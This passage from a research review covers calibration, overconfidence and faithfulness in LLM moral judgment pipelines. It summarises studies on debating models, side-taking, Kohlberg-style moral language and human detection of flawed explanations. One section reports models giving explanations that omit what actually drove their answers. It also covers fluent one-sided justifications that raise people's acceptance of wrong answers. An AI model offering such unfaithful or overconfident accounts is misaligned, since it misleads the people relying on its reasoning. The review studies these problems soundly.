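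### Debaters who both expect to win

A model's confidence can rise even when an opponent argues the other side. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions and privately estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% after three rounds.

Only one side can win, so the two sides' true probabilities must average 50%. The final estimates were therefore about 33 points too high on average, whichever side argued better. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Even when told they had exactly a 50% chance, models raised their estimates to 57.1%. Prompting the models to consider why they might lose limited the rise to about 3 points.

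The models were estimating their chances of winning a debate, which is different from being right, and a model may overstate its chances when it is assigned a side to argue. The models also date from early 2025 or before. But when Liu and colleagues had personas debate Reddit stories, the personas showed a similar rise in confidence.

The same arithmetic can test a moral pipeline without a correct answer to compare against. A tester can ask the model in one call how likely it is that the nurse should tell the daughter, and in a separate call how likely it is that she should not. If the answers are 80% and 70%, at least one is too high.

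### Taking sides where people are divided

In a final stage, a model may also choose a side on a question it would have left open if asked directly. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including 43 moral dilemmas on which at most 70% of 25 people had given the same answer. In one dilemma, bone marrow from one patient could save four others from paralysis but would paralyse the donor.

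Each model answered the dilemmas directly, compared two written arguments for opposite answers, and judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. In each task, it could say the matter was debatable or call a tie, and the table shows how often it did.

| Model | Direct answer | Comparing two arguments | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
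| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 3.1% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.1% | 14.0% | 18.6% |

All five models took sides more often as judges. On 100 Reddit stories, four of them again became less neutral after a debate, but Llama 3.1 8B became more neutral.

This doesn't prove that the models became surer about the dilemmas. The judging prompts asked which argument was better on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and one essay can be clearly better than another even when the question remains open. But a synthesis stage that receives a risk brief and a benefit brief also compares two arguments, and it could pick the better-written brief and present that brief's conclusion as the answer to the moral question.

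Scoring each argument separately, instead of comparing them, produced more ties on the moral dilemmas in four of the five models. Separate scores also matched the spread of human answers better. When Radharapu and colleagues did not offer GPT-4o a neutral option, it often picked a side, so a synthesis prompt that allows only yes or no can hide uncertainty the model would otherwise have expressed.

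### Reasons that sound mature

The wording of a verdict is even weaker evidence of careful judgment than the number given with it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* scores the wording using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. A nurse who keeps a secret because she might lose her job is reasoning at the first stage. If she keeps it because the rules of her profession require it, she is at the fourth, and if she appeals to human dignity, she is near the top.

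Thirteen language models answered six dilemmas with a direct prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a prompt to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models assigned a stage of moral reasoning to each explanation. They put 86% of explanations at the fifth or sixth stage, where only about 20% of people's reasoning usually falls. The average stage was 5.20 with the direct prompt, 5.48 with chain-of-thought and 5.61 with the philosopher prompt.

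The paper found no statistically significant differences between prompts and concludes that prompting has no effect. But with only 13 models, it could easily have missed a real effect of a third or half of a stage. Even direct answers averaged above stage 5, so if a pipeline's last paragraph appeals to dignity and universal rights, a single prompt would probably have produced the same language.

The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches. Their explanations were at the highest stages, but their choices seemed to belong to the third or fourth. DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both built to reason, had the smallest mismatches.

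However, this measure assigns a stage to the choice, whereas Kohlberg classified people's reasons. The nurse could keep the secret out of either fear or respect. No human checked the stages, and the judging models may favor the kind of moral language their training rewarded. The evidence that models use elevated language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their reasons contradict their choices.

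### When reflection lowers confidence

More reflection doesn't always make a model surer. In *How does reasoning affect ethical moral task results*, an informal experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model's stated confidence fell as the prompts required more reflection, but so did its accuracy. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) had models critically examine their reasoning before estimating their confidence again. This reduced overconfidence in DeepSeek and o3-mini, particularly on hard factual questions, but worsened Claude's calibration.

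*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence before and after it reasons. After training, the change in confidence was more favorable on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. A model's reasoning can therefore contain useful information about whether its answer is right, at least if developers train the model to use it.

By contrast, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident. The task was to judge how confident experts were in claims about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%. For the nurse, learning the medicine's name would probably help more than another stage of reasoning.

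None of these four studies tested a staged moral pipeline, but Thomas and colleagues did. On ETHICS, their Thought Experiment pipeline had more than twice the calibration error of the direct prompt.

Written hesitation isn't a reliable sign of care either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that QwQ-32B's reasoning went back and forth between alternatives, with phrases like "but wait", and that its moral conclusions still did not stay the same when the prompt format changed.

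### Does the text show what produced the verdict?

The best argument for visible stages is that a reader can find a faulty premise, such as the one about the heart medicine. But that premise explains the verdict only if the verdict depended on it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer.

A model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites later work that found unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

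The evidence from moral cases is somewhat better. In 30 cases, *MoReBench* replaced a model's own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite action, which sometimes changed the model's choice. The paper calls the reasoning "moderately faithful". The text can therefore influence the verdict, but the model's own reasoning may still leave out other influences.

Splitting the question may make the reasoning more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions earlier research in which breaking a question into subquestions had this effect, judged by how well the intermediate steps matched the final answer. This makes sense if the last call receives only the handoffs, because the case can then influence the verdict only through text that a reader can inspect. But then the handoffs can't be checked against the case in the last call, so a medicine invented by an earlier stage would go undetected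 there. If the last call receives the case again, it can give the same verdict it would have given without the earlier stages.

### Do readers find the faulty premise?

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short moral scenario, and a model's verdict with its reasoning, and was then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

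| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of readers would therefore notice an error like the heart medicine if they had the original case. Most would miss an omission, such as a risk reply that leaves out the doctor's finding about the patient's capacity. Omissions were also the most common fault in the explanations of six current and older models. Because people were told in the question to look for an error, ordinary readers might notice even fewer errors.

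People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Agreement may have made them less careful, but the question about errors came first, so finding an error may have made people disagree. Those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation.

A confident tone lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Even a polite hedge such as "it is possible that" could be useful if it makes readers check the explanation.

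Adding a model as a checker has similar limits. Six models found 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. Prompting specifically for omissions caught 90% of them, but it also produced false error reports for half of the sound explanations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared kinds of explanation. They gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Most couldn't solve the problems themselves.

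| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

When Palod and colleagues showed people the full reasoning, they accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones as with no explanation. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that seeing the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, though acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 4 points. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance.

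People were also poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), though they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. A synthesis stage that writes a smooth defence of its verdict gives the nurse this kind of explanation. Showing her the arguments for telling and for silence side by side might help her more, though this has not been tested on moral questions.

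Links to evidence may also help. *PaperTrail* (2026), in a review of earlier studies, reports that explanations tend to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources people can check reduce reliance on wrong ones. This is another reason to have each stage in the nurse's pipeline quote the sentence in the case that supports its claim.

### What calibration can mean when people disagree

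Calibration normally compares confidence with how often an answer is right, which is hard to do if nobody agrees on what is right. One alternative is to compare the spread of a model's verdicts with the spread of people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) asks a model about a dilemma as many times as there are human judgments of it, and measures the gap

$$\Delta = \left|P_{\text{human}} - P_{\text{model}}\right|$$

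where each *P* is the share of verdicts that call the act acceptable. Suppose 15 of 25 people (60%) find it acceptable for the nurse to tell the daughter, and a model approves in 24 of 25 runs (96%). The gap is 0.36. Yet if the majority view counts as the correct label, the model is right 96% of the time.

A model can therefore agree closely with people and still be poorly calibrated in this sense, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found across a range of models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models tend to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagree. Training on a small number of human decisions made models express indecision more often, but they did not fully learn when people are undecided. *Dropouts in Confidence*, by Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, likewise contrasts people's considerable uncertainty about moral dilemmas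 with language models' overconfidence.

A small gap isn't always a good sign, however. A model could match a 60–40 split by answering at random in those proportions, and a nurse who asked it once would get one verdict and wouldn't learn that people disagree. It would be more useful for the model to answer every time that about 60% of people would approve of telling the daughter. Researchers could then compare that figure with a survey.

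Small samples also limit the precision of this comparison. If 25 people and 25 model runs were drawn from the same evenly divided population, the average gap between them would still be about 0.11 by chance.

The share of people who approve is also not the probability that they are right. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that a model needn't stay neutral on every question that divides people. If a community were evenly split on whether nurses should keep poor patients' secrets as carefully as rich patients', a 50–50 answer would match opinion but still be bad.

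A model can match people's verdicts without matching their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people on 500 items based on ETHICS. The models often agreed with the majority but weighed considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises differently from people. In the nurse's case, some people may disagree because they imagine different medicines, and others because they differ on when danger justifies breaking a confidence. Naming the medicine could settle the first disagreement but not the second. A pipeline could therefore give an ordinary probability for the danger, which can be checked against hospital records, and separately report how people divide once they know which medicine he stopped taking.
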